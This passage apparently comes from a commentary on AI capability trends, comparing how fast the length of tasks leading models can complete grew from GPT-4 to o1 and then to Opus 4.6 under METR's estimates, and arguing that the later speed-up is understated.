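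The length of tasks that leading models could complete rose tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) and OpenAI's o1 (40 minutes, December 2024), which covered most of the easy part of the scale. Over the next 14 months, up to Opus 4.6, it rose almost eightfold even by METR's lowest corrected estimate, though this part of the scale is harder. If Fithian's conversion is right, METR's chart understates how much progress sped up after 2024.
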